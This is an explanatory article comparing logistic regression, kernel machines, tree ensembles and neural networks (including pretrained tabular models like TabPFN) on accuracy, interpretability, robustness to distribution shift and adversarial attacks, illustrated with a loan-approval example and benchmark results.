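# Conventional Machine Learning and Neural Networks Compared for Robustness: Capability Against Simplicity

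## The two kinds of model, and what robustness and simplicity mean

Machine learning fits a mathematical function, called a model, to past examples and then applies it to new cases. Neural networks are the best-known family of models. They consist of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts all the weights together. They range from small classifiers to the large language models behind chatbots. The other families, including logistic regression, kernel machines and decision trees, are mostly older and are called conventional models.

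Many decisions can be made with either kind of model. A lender deciding whether to approve a loan might have ten facts about each applicant (income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments and so on) and several thousand records of past borrowers who did or did not repay. Both a logistic regression and a neural network can learn from those records. According to a common rule of thumb, the network can do more but is easier to attack and harder to analyse, so the lender has to trade capability against robustness and simplicity. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "robust" and "simple" mean, and people use both words in more than one way.

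### From ten facts to a decision

Logistic regression is a linear model. It multiplies each fact by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant to get a score: s = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability of repayment, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.69, and the lender approves anyone above a chosen cutoff. The model has eleven learned numbers. An extra unit of debt changes the score by the same amount for every applicant. This makes the model easy to follow, but it also means the model cannot learn that debt matters more for people with short job histories unless someone adds a feature that combines the two.

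A kernel machine scores an applicant by how closely they resemble past borrowers. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, write the score as f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where xᵢ is the i-th past borrower, K measures similarity and αᵢ is a learned weight. One common choice of K, the Gaussian kernel, equals 1 for two identical applicants and falls towards 0 as they grow less alike. Resembling a past borrower raises the score if that borrower's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. With 5,000 past borrowers, the model has up to 5,000 weights, and the lender must also keep the borrowers' records because the formula uses them.

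A decision tree is a branching series of tests. A tree for loan applications might test whether debt is above 40% of income and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. Each route ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. A tree six levels deep has at most 63 tests and 64 leaves, but any one applicant goes through at most six tests.

Tree ensembles combine many such trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the records, and the forest averages the trees' outputs. In gradient boosting, each new tree learns to correct the earlier trees' remaining errors, and the model adds the trees' outputs together. Five hundred trees of six levels contain up to 31,500 tests, and one application passes through 3,000 of them.

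A small neural network for the same loan might have two middle layers of 64 units each. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of the ten facts and replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and a final unit combines the second layer's outputs into a score, which the logistic formula again turns into a probability. This network has 4,929 learned numbers. The zeroing step makes it flexible, because without that step the stacked sums would reduce to a single weighted sum. Without the two middle layers, the network would be a logistic regression, so the two kinds of model are less distinct than their names suggest. Yadav and colleagues also point to results showing that kernel machines approximate neural networks in certain regimes.

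### Attack and shift

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition is broad enough to cover two different worries. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, reports that the research literature commonly separates them.

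One worry is deliberate attack. An applicant who works out which figures matter might try to turn a refusal into an approval by moving a balance between accounts the day before applying. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such inputs. The other worry is distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data without an attacker's involvement. This can happen when a recession arrives or the lender opens branches in a new region, and applicants no longer resemble the borrowers in the records.

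A model can do well under one type of change and badly under another. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. They want any claim of robustness to name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the acceptable level and the test conditions. "The model stays at least 85% accurate on applications from the new region" meets that standard, while "The model is robust" does not. Even the more specific claim does not cover what a dishonest applicant could do.

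### Measuring an attack

Any model will change its answer if the attacker may change the input enough. Testers therefore set an attack budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. They usually measure the change in one of two ways. Suppose the lender has rescaled every fact to between 0 and 1, and an attacker raises stated income by 0.03 and lowers stated debt by 0.04.

- The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single fact, here 0.04.
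- The ℓ2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

The difference between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures grows with the number of inputs. If an attacker shifts all ten facts by 0.04, the ℓ∞ change is still 0.04, but the ℓ2 change is about 0.13. For image classifiers, a typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to eight of its 255 steps of brightness. Yadav and colleagues used this budget to train attack-resistant models on small pictures of clothing. Loan applications have no equally natural budget. A change of 0.04 may be a trivial sum on one scale and a whole missed payment on another, and applicants cannot change some facts at all, such as their age. For their tests on tabular data (rows and named columns), Yadav and colleagues switched to an attack designed to produce only valid inputs.

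Three accuracy figures describe a model. Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past applications. The model gets 900 right when the applications are unaltered, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The lender then runs its strongest attack within the budget, and the model still gets 700 right, so its robust accuracy is 70%. For 550 of those 700, a mathematical proof shows that no change within the budget could make the answer wrong, so its certified accuracy is 55%.

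*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) bases such a proof on the margin by which the correct answer outscores its nearest rival. If the smallest margin anywhere within the budget is above zero, the answer is safe. Certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy, since an answer that is safe against every permitted change is safe against the ones the attacker tried. The 150 applications that withstood the attack but have no proof are unresolved. A better attack might break some of them, and a better proof might cover others, so the lender knows only that the model's true worst-case accuracy lies between 55% and 70%. Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack overstates how robust the model is.

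None of these figures means much alone. A model that approves every loan application is perfectly robust, because no change to an application affects its output. If 80% of borrowers repay, its clean, robust and certified accuracy are all 80%.

The attacker's knowledge matters as well as the budget. NIST (2025) separates white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing beyond what they can learn by submitting inputs and observing the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might, for instance, know the type of model but not its weights. Black-box attacks are the more practical threat, while white-box tests show how bad the worst case could be. *Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the terms open-box and closed-box, and warns that more detailed outputs can make an attack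 more likely to succeed. For example, a lender that replies "refused, probability 0.48" reveals more than one that replies only "refused".

Publishing a simple model can make it easier to game, because a lender that lets applicants check its scoring formula also gives them white-box access. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, since improving a credit score should mean becoming a better credit risk. That seems right when applicants raise their scores by paying off debt, but less so when they do it by moving debt between accounts.

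### Three meanings of simple

Sometimes "simple" means having few parameters, the numbers set during training. This is close to what the NCSC means by a model's capacity, which depends on its architecture and size. The NCSC warns that too much capacity for the available data can lead a model to memorise training records, give attackers room to hide malware, and leave larger regions of possible inputs where the model behaves unreliably. A neural network does not always have more parameters than a conventional model; the loan network above has fewer than the 500-tree ensemble. Parameter counts also don't determine how well a model predicts. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, notes that deep networks succeed with vastly more parameters than training examples, but is concerned with whether anyone can estimate how reliable their predictions are.

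Simplicity can also mean that a person can read the model. For structured data, Rudin often judges this by sparsity, measured by the number of leaves or logical conditions in the model, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, give or take two. One of Rudin's examples uses three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. A model can be hard to read without being secret. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that anyone with access to a network can look at its parameters, but that it is hard to connect millions of numbers to concepts people care about.

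Engineers who need guarantees care instead about whether a computer can answer questions about the model quickly. One such question is whether any change within the budget would turn a given approval into a refusal. For a logistic regression, a computer can answer this with one pass over the ten weights, and for a single tree it can check the leaves one by one. Ensembles, Gaussian kernel machines and networks have no such general shortcut. For networks, finding the exact answer is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

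| Model for the loan | Size | Can a person read it? | Can a computer quickly find the worst permitted change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ten facts | 11 numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian kernel machine, 5,000 past borrowers | Up to 5,000 weights, plus the records | Only by looking at similar past cases | Not in general |
| One decision tree, six levels | Up to 63 tests | Yes, one route at a time | Yes |
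| Ensemble of 500 such trees | Up to 31,500 tests | No | Not in general |
| Neural network, two layers of 64 units | 4,929 numbers | No | Not in general |

A model can be simple in one sense but not in another. A linear spam filter with a weight for each of 50,000 words is large, and nobody would read all of it, but a computer can find its worst case immediately. The 500-tree ensemble is a conventional model but isn't simple in any of the three senses, so a lender that replaced its neural network with one would not gain simplicity.

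### The rule of thumb as a set of claims

Official advice leans towards the rule. The NCSC tells developers to start with classical, highly interpretable techniques where possible and says that using a neural network "should be a deliberate choice". In NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, a joint publication with security agencies from several other countries, the British centre and its US counterpart say more cautiously that there "may be benefits" to simpler, more transparent models. They add that architecture and parameter count affect how well a model copes with changed inputs, without saying in which direction. To test the rule, it helps to break it into parts:

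1. On the same task, a neural network reaches higher clean accuracy than the best conventional model.
2. Under the same attack budget, the network is easier to push into error.
3. It is harder for people and for computers to establish what the network will do.
4. Where a simpler model is good enough, people making high-stakes decisions should therefore prefer it.

Researchers dispute more of this rule than its popularity suggests. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, as a lender's are. Rudin also points out that a well-known chart of the trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, has no quantities on its axes and is not based on data.

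Papers disagree about whether simple models are more vulnerable to attack than complex ones. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, reported wide acceptance that shallow models are more vulnerable than deep ones. A few months later, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) treated the opposite view, that deep models are more vulnerable, as the "preconceived notion" and presented experiments against it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks on which every classifier from a simple class is fragile and only a more complex one can be robust, so greater complexity does not always make a model more fragile. Yadav and colleagues, however, found kernel machines harder to attack than ordinarily trained networks. The findings conflict partly because "simple" means a linear model in one paper and a kernel machine with thousands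 of terms in another.

The advice in the last claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, Rudin suggests a possible mandate against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, so the lender would lose no accuracy. Under the stronger version, "good enough", the lender would use a logistic regression that is a percentage point worse than the network, provided that the lender can accept the extra bad loans and wrongful refusals.

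## How accurate each kind is, on simple tasks, hard tasks and changed data

If nobody is trying to cheat the lender, the only question is which model gets more applications right. For many years, the best choice for data like the lender's was a conventional model, usually gradient-boosted trees. Neural networks are now more accurate on such data, but their lead is much smaller than it is on pictures and text.

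### Trees against networks on tables

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows from each. They tried about 400 random settings of each model on each dataset, so careless tuning could not explain a poor result. The tree ensembles performed better than the networks at every tuning budget.

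To find out why, they altered the data and checked which models lost accuracy. In one experiment they averaged each training label with those of similar rows, which removes abrupt patterns. This made the trees much less accurate but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not been learning those patterns. For example, a tree can switch from "approve" to "refuse" at exactly 40% debt, whereas a network tends to fit a gradual change there.

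In another experiment, boosted trees lost little accuracy even after the least useful half of the columns was deleted. Ordinary tables evidently contain many uninformative columns, and these hurt plain networks more than trees. Part of the reason is that a tree tests one column at a time, while a plain network starts by mixing all the columns together. The network would learn about equally well if the columns were replaced with weighted blends of one another, so it gains nothing from a column like "missed payments" being meaningful on its own.

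When selecting datasets, they dropped any on which a logistic or linear regression came within 5% of both a network and boosted trees. That makes sense for comparing complex models, but it matters for the lender because it removes the cases in which a simple model would have been enough.

### Networks that arrive already trained

The networks in that contest learned each table from scratch. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model that Hollmann and colleagues developed at the University of Freiburg, is instead trained once, on a huge number of artificial tables. It then makes predictions on a new table from the labelled rows it is shown.

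To make an artificial table, a program draws a random web of causes and effects, computes each quantity in the web from its causes by some random formula plus noise, and picks one quantity as the thing to predict. The network sees some rows with their labels and must guess the labels of the rest. Neuralk-AI (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, a report on a rival set of models, sets out the mathematics. Write D for the labelled rows, x for a new row, y for its unknown label and φ for the process that generated the table. The ideal prediction is

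p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

The ideal prediction is an average over every process that could have produced this table, with each process weighted by how plausible the labelled rows make it. Nobody can compute this average for a realistic range of processes. Training instead adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log q(y | x, D) over the artificial tables, where q is the probability the network gives to the right label, and this pushes its output towards the ideal average. The method works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones.

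The lender would give TabPFN its past loans and a new application and get back a probability, with no training or tuning. Like a kernel machine, TabPFN needs the old records when it makes a prediction, and it may also use them in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that the second version's predictions closely track a weighted vote among the labelled rows (a correlation of 0.89). The weights come from a late layer of the network, so the measure of similarity is learned, whereas a Gaussian kernel's is fixed by a formula.

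Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that that version took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest rival classifiers tuned for four hours. It handled tables of up to 10,000 rows. Prior Labs (2026) reports in *TabPFN-3.5* that its September 2026 model takes a million rows and 6,000 columns, and has 220 million parameters, compared with 7 million in the 2025 classifier.

Biloš and colleagues at Morgan Stanley also measured how much accuracy this adds. On 49 classification datasets, each split ten times into 80% labelled rows and 20% test rows, the 2025 TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, averaged 0.828. The gap of 0.026 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047. For every 1,000 applications, that would be 26 more correct decisions, or about 15% fewer mistakes.

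On a subset of 24 datasets in the same work, an ordinary network trained afresh on each table got 85.0% right, XGBoost 86.3% and TabPFN 88.2%. TabPFN's gain therefore came with its pretraining rather than from being a network. On the 16 datasets with category columns, such as occupation or region, the researchers gave XGBoost its own built-in way of handling categories, and the two models scored almost the same, 0.774 for TabPFN and 0.773 for XGBoost. TabPFN's lead in the 49-dataset comparison may therefore partly reflect how that comparison encoded categories for the trees.

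### The TabArena leaderboard

TabArena, a public benchmark that keeps accepting new models, is the broadest ongoing comparison. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose its 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. At the launch in June 2025, they found that the best networks did about as well as boosted trees or better.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. An untuned random forest sits at 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win about ten comparisons out of eleven. Because Elo counts wins whatever their size, the benchmark also reports improvability, the share of a model's error that the best method on the same data would have avoided. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full table of 99 entries as it stood in October 2026. These are some of its rows:

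| Entry | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP, tuned | Network trained on each table | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Readable sum of curves | 1,254 | 20.6% |
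| Random forest, untuned | Averaged trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

The "tuned" entries also combine several versions of the model. Based on these ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the tuned LightGBM in about 93% of comparisons, while RealMLP should beat it in only about 59%. The first claim in the rule of thumb, that a network is more accurate than the best conventional model, now holds on this benchmark, and pretraining accounts for most of the margin. The top places change quickly. TabPFN-3.5 was first when Prior Labs announced it in September and fourth in the October table. By 16 November the list had grown to 109 entries, and another pretrained network, LimiX-2, was first.

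The lead is less consistent in particular fields. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a strong boosted-tree program, and finds that the network does better on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. On hospital data, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) finds that XGBoost beats TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759), but falls slightly behind on smaller tables about diabetes and heart disease.

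### Pictures

Pictures are a much harder test for conventional models. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks and ships. Random guessing gets 10% right. Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so a model receives 3,072 numbers.

A linear model that works directly on those numbers reaches about 37% accuracy, a figure that Coates, Lee and Ng cited in a 2011 study of image features. It has one weight per pixel value for each class, so it can learn only a blurred template of an average cat. If the cat moves a few pixels to the left, nearly every number changes and the template no longer fits.

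Coates, Lee and Ng kept a linear classifier but changed its input. A simple clustering method first found common small patterns in the photographs, such as edges and spots of colour, and the classifier then used 4,000 measurements of where those patterns appeared. This raised accuracy to 79.6%.

Kernel machines can be more accurate if their measure of similarity suits pictures. In 2020 Shankar and colleagues designed a kernel that compares two photographs patch by patch and combines the results in stages, copying the layout of a neural network. It reached 90% accuracy. The network with the corresponding layout, which learned its features from the data instead of using a fixed measure of similarity, reached 96%. Later that year Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google reported 99.5% with a large network pretrained on hundreds of millions of other pictures.

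| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear model on raw pixels | 37% |
| Linear model on 4,000 pattern measurements | 80% |
| Kernel machine designed for pictures | 90% |
| Network with the same layout as that kernel | 96% |
| Large pretrained network | 99.5% |

Going from 90% to 99.5% removes 19 of every 20 mistakes. On tables, going from XGBoost to TabPFN removed about three in 20.

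Tasks differ in whether people have already found the useful features. In loan data, "missed payments in the past year" summarizes hundreds of transactions, and people chose it because they knew it was relevant to repayment. A weighted sum of ten such features can predict repayment fairly well. In an image, the brightness of one pixel tells you almost nothing by itself. A useful feature such as "has pointed ears" is a complicated function of hundreds of pixels, which a person or a training procedure has to construct.

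### Words and software

Conventional models suit some text tasks but not others. Word counts give them enough information to sort documents into categories, which is why linear spam filters work. But counts don't record word order, so they are identical for "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank".

Even so, word counts hold up surprisingly well. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a larger companion to TabArena, compares two ways of turning text columns into numbers that trees can use. Summaries produced by a large language model worked better for short entries, while classical weighted word counts generally worked better for long ones. However, each summary had only 32 numbers, and newer tabular networks take in the text itself. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported that its strongest version of TabPFN beat the best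 non-foundation model on 98% of the test splits in STRABLE, a set of 108 tables with columns of names, addresses and notes.

No conventional model competes with neural networks at writing a report or repairing a program. Logistic regression, kernel machines and trees take a fixed list of inputs and return a label or a number. In a piece of writing, each word depends on everything before it. Older language models counted how often short word sequences occurred, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. Nearly every longer passage is therefore new, and the counts don't help. A network can apply what it learned from similar words in similar positions. To use a simpler model for such work, the lender would have to narrow the task, for instance by asking for a category instead of a written assessment.

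### Do accuracy and readability conflict?

Rudin's view that accuracy and readability need not conflict on data like the lender's rests on examples and on a general argument.

The best-known example is the set of three rules for predicting rearrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that may draw on more than a hundred facts about a person. In another example, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in 2018 to explain black-box models of home-equity loans. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model that combined ten sub-scores, and the team found it about as accurate as the black-box models they had tried.

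The general argument concerns what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the error of model f, and f* the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is then

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

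where θ is the loss of accuracy that one is willing to call negligible. If the lender's best model is wrong 10% of the time and θ is one percentage point, R holds every model that is wrong at most 11% of the time. Rudin reasons that when this set is large, it is likely to contain at least one model that a person can read.

A large Rashomon set could in principle consist entirely of complicated models, but in a 2022 paper Semenova, Rudin and Parr gave conditions under which it must contain a simple one. If every model in F has a simple model within some small distance, then any Rashomon set wide enough to contain a ball of that radius must contain a simple model. Measuring the whole set is usually impractical, so they proposed checking whether quite different methods all reach similar accuracy on a dataset. If they do, the set is probably large. Semenova and Rudin later argued, with other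 colleagues, that noise enlarges the set. For example, whether somebody repays a loan depends on illness, divorce and luck that no application records, and this missing information limits complicated models as much as simple ones.

The argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists for a given dataset, so it has to be tested case by case. The explainable boosting machine in the TabArena table is a good test. It sums one curve for each column and a few curves for pairs of columns, so a person can plot every part of it. On the 38 classification datasets it rates 1,302, against 1,365 for tuned XGBoost, so it should win about two in five comparisons between them. It also beats untuned XGBoost, which rates 1,225. These results are close to what Rudin predicts. A plain linear model is well behind, at 1,070.

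Simple models do even better on gene-activity tables, which have few patients and thousands of columns. *TabOmics* (2026) reports AUC scores for eight very wide datasets, most of them medical. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks most weights to zero beats XGBoost on seven of the eight datasets and comes within 0.03 of the 2025 TabPFN on all eight. With so little data, a more flexible model can't reliably learn much more.

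Madelon, an artificial dataset, shows the opposite. The answer depends on several columns in combination, none of which helps alone, and hundreds of other columns are useless. In *RAD-TFM* (2026), logistic regression scores an AUC of only 0.607 on it, while TabPFN scores 0.941 and CatBoost 0.907. An ordinary neural network scores only 0.625, as the work of Grinsztajn and colleagues on useless columns would suggest. The features have names but carry no meaning individually, and the simple model fails as it does on pixels.

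For pictures, Rudin proposes making the network itself more readable. In 2019, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, built a bird-recognition network that explains each answer by showing which parts of the picture resemble parts of training pictures. It was at most 3.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks. This supports the view that a network can be made readable without losing much accuracy, but it isn't evidence in favor of conventional models.

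Rudin also argues that people who can read a model notice when a column is miscoded or when the model relies on something irrelevant, and then improve the data. Rudin's example is a network for X-ray images that relied on the word "portable" printed on the image, which identified the equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's bones. Benchmarks don't measure the benefit of such repairs because their data is fixed in advance.

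Pretrained networks provide the strongest evidence against Rudin's argument. When Rudin wrote, the most accurate black-box models for tabular data were usually boosted-tree ensembles, and readable models were almost as accurate. Networks such as TabPFN-3.5 now beat tuned boosted trees on most datasets, and no readable model in the October table comes close to them. The size of the gain still depends on the case. A lender may care a great deal about 26 extra correct decisions in 1,000, the gain in the comparison by Biloš and colleagues, but would hardly notice a gain as small as the one on the gene tables.

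### A simple model in the wrong hospital

Every figure so far comes from test rows that resemble the training rows. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that all 51 TabArena datasets use random splits, so the benchmark never tests a model on data from a new region or a later year, although models in use have to handle both.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, offered its customers a model that rescored each patient every 15 minutes and raised an alert when the score exceeded a chosen threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a conventional one, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health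 systems between 2013 and 2015.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's own documents.

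At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%). It identified 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from how sepsis was defined. Billing codes and clinical criteria identify different patients, so a model trained on one will look worse when tested against the other. The case shows that a simple model can fail badly at new hospitals, but not that a network would have done better, since nobody tested one alongside it. The hospitals also could not take advantage of the model's simplicity, because Epic did not disclose the formula.

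### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

Clean accuracy is quite a good guide to choosing a model for pictures, although the Michigan result suggested otherwise. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on it, but the ranking barely changed. The best network fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a simpler linear classifier using 256,000 random image features, the closest thing to a conventional model in the study, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

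In 2021, Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to many more datasets and kinds of model, including random forests, kernel machines and nearest-neighbour methods. On changed versions of CIFAR-10, networks and conventional models fell along the same line, so a model's accuracy on the original pictures predicted its accuracy on the changed ones fairly well, whatever its type. The pattern failed in some cases, including one with tissue slides from different hospitals, where models with nearly the same accuracy on slides from the training hospitals varied widely on slides from a new one.

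D'Amour and colleagues at Google found a related problem in 2020. They trained copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies did equally well on ordinary tests, which put them in the same Rashomon set, but some did much worse than others on pictures from a type of eye camera that was not in the training data. Ordinary test accuracy could not be used to predict which copies would do well on the new pictures.

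For tables, the main evidence is TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt published in 2023. It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as health, finance and education, each with a realistic change between the training and test data. In a task on hospital readmission, the test patients were admitted through a different route from those in the training data. The researchers compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, standard networks and methods designed to cope with such changes. As with pictures, models that were more accurate before the change tended to be more accurate after it. Boosted trees were consistently among the best. The methods designed for changed data sometimes lost less accuracy, but mostly because they were less accurate before the change. Accuracy fell most where the share of positive cases had changed most.

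In one type of shift, the lender's applicants change but the relationship between their finances and repayment stays the same. For example, more young people apply, but those with given finances repay as often as before. In another type, the relationship itself changes, as when people with the same income and debts default more often after a recession. A flexible model that learned the old relationship in detail can cope with the first type if its training data included enough young applicants, but it can't learn the second from old data. In a 2023 study of five tabular datasets, Liu and colleagues found that changed relationships were the more common type, and that accuracy on the original data was then a much less reliable predictor of accuracy on the new data. Switching from trees to a network does not solve this, but collecting recent repayment outcomes might.

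### Pretraining and changed data

Pretraining is the only thing that has clearly made models more accurate on changed data than their ordinary test scores would predict, at least for pictures. OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, in 2021. Radford and colleagues compared it with an older network, ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both got 76.2% right on ImageNet's own test. On sketches of the same objects, the older network got 25.2% and CLIP got 60.2%. On photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, the older network got 32.6% and CLIP got 72.3%.

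Two networks with the same clean accuracy differed by 35 to 40 points on changed data. Later experiments by Fang and colleagues traced most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training pictures. The advantage also shrank when Radford's team adjusted CLIP to fit ImageNet more closely. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine points, but its average accuracy on the changed sets fell slightly.

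Pretrained tabular networks have not shown the same advantage. BeyondArena has 103 datasets with random splits, 21 whose test rows come from a later period, and 18 whose test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Purucker and colleagues found in June 2026 that the pretrained networks led on small tables with random splits but trailed tuned boosted trees and ordinary networks on unfamiliar groups and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also trailed on later periods, mostly because those tables tend to be large. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped to create TabPFN, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

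They also tested the effect of ignoring the groups and splitting the rows at random. On two datasets this changed the ranking of models considerably, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. A lender that plans to open in a new region should therefore hold back whole regions for testing when it compares models.

TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap. Prior Labs reports that it matches the best competing models on unfamiliar groups and later periods when the table has at most 100,000 rows. For some datasets, however, the company's test gave TabPFN each row's group, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual procedure. Across tables of all sizes, the most accurate models on changed data were ordinary networks carefully tuned on each table, rather than trees or pretrained networks.

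One plausible reason for the contrast with CLIP is the difference in pretraining data. CLIP's pretraining pictures included sketches and badly framed household objects, so the changed tests partly resembled them. TabPFN trains on artificial tables, from which it can learn how columns generally relate but not how one hospital differs from another. Like a boosted tree, it has to learn that from the rows the user supplies.

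## How an attacker changes a decision in each kind of model

An attacker looks for a particular change that will turn a refusal into an approval. For a logistic regression, a short formula gives that change. For a decision tree, the attacker searches the leaves for one that gives an approval. For a kernel machine or a neural network, the attacker usually follows the slope of the score.

### Linear models

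The lender's logistic regression computes the score s = w·x + b, where w·x means w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀. The constant b includes the cutoff, so the lender approves anyone whose score is above zero. If an applicant changes the facts x by δ, the score changes by w·δ. A refused applicant needs the score to rise by more than the margin, |w·x + b|, and wants the smallest δ that achieves this.

Suppose the budget lets the applicant shift each fact by at most ε. The best attack shifts every fact by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This moves the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w₁₀|), and setting that equal to the margin gives the smallest ε that reaches the cutoff. The same reasoning works for other measures of size:

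smallest change = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, the most that an input change of size 1 can move the score. Its value depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's budget.

| What the budget limits | Dual norm of the weights | The attacker's best change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any fact (ℓ∞) | Sum of the absolute weights | Shift every fact by the same amount |
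| Square root of the summed squares (ℓ2) | Square root of the summed squared weights, ‖w‖₂ | Shift each fact in proportion to its weight |
| Total of all the changes (ℓ1) | Largest absolute weight | Shift only the fact with the largest weight |

If a refused applicant's score is 0.3 below the cutoff and the absolute weights add up to 6, shifting all ten facts by just over 0.05 is enough to reverse the decision. Real applicants can't change all ten. If they can change only three, whose absolute weights add up to 2, they must shift each by just over 0.15.

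Under the ℓ∞ measure, the number of inputs strongly affects how small a change an attacker needs. Take a linear model with d equal weights and ‖w‖₂ = 1, and an input whose margin is 1. Each weight is 1/√d, so the absolute weights add up to √d and the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the decision boundary is 1/√d. With four inputs, the attacker has to shift each input by 0.5. With 10,000 inputs, a shift of 0.01 is enough, which in an image is less than three of a pixel's 255 brightness steps. Random shifts of 0.01 would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, but the attacker's shifts all push the score the same way and move it by 1. A model with many inputs can therefore be fragile even if, like this one, it has no layers.

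Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% wrong. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's weight, the model got 99% wrong. People can still read the altered digits, because the originals are almost entirely black and white.

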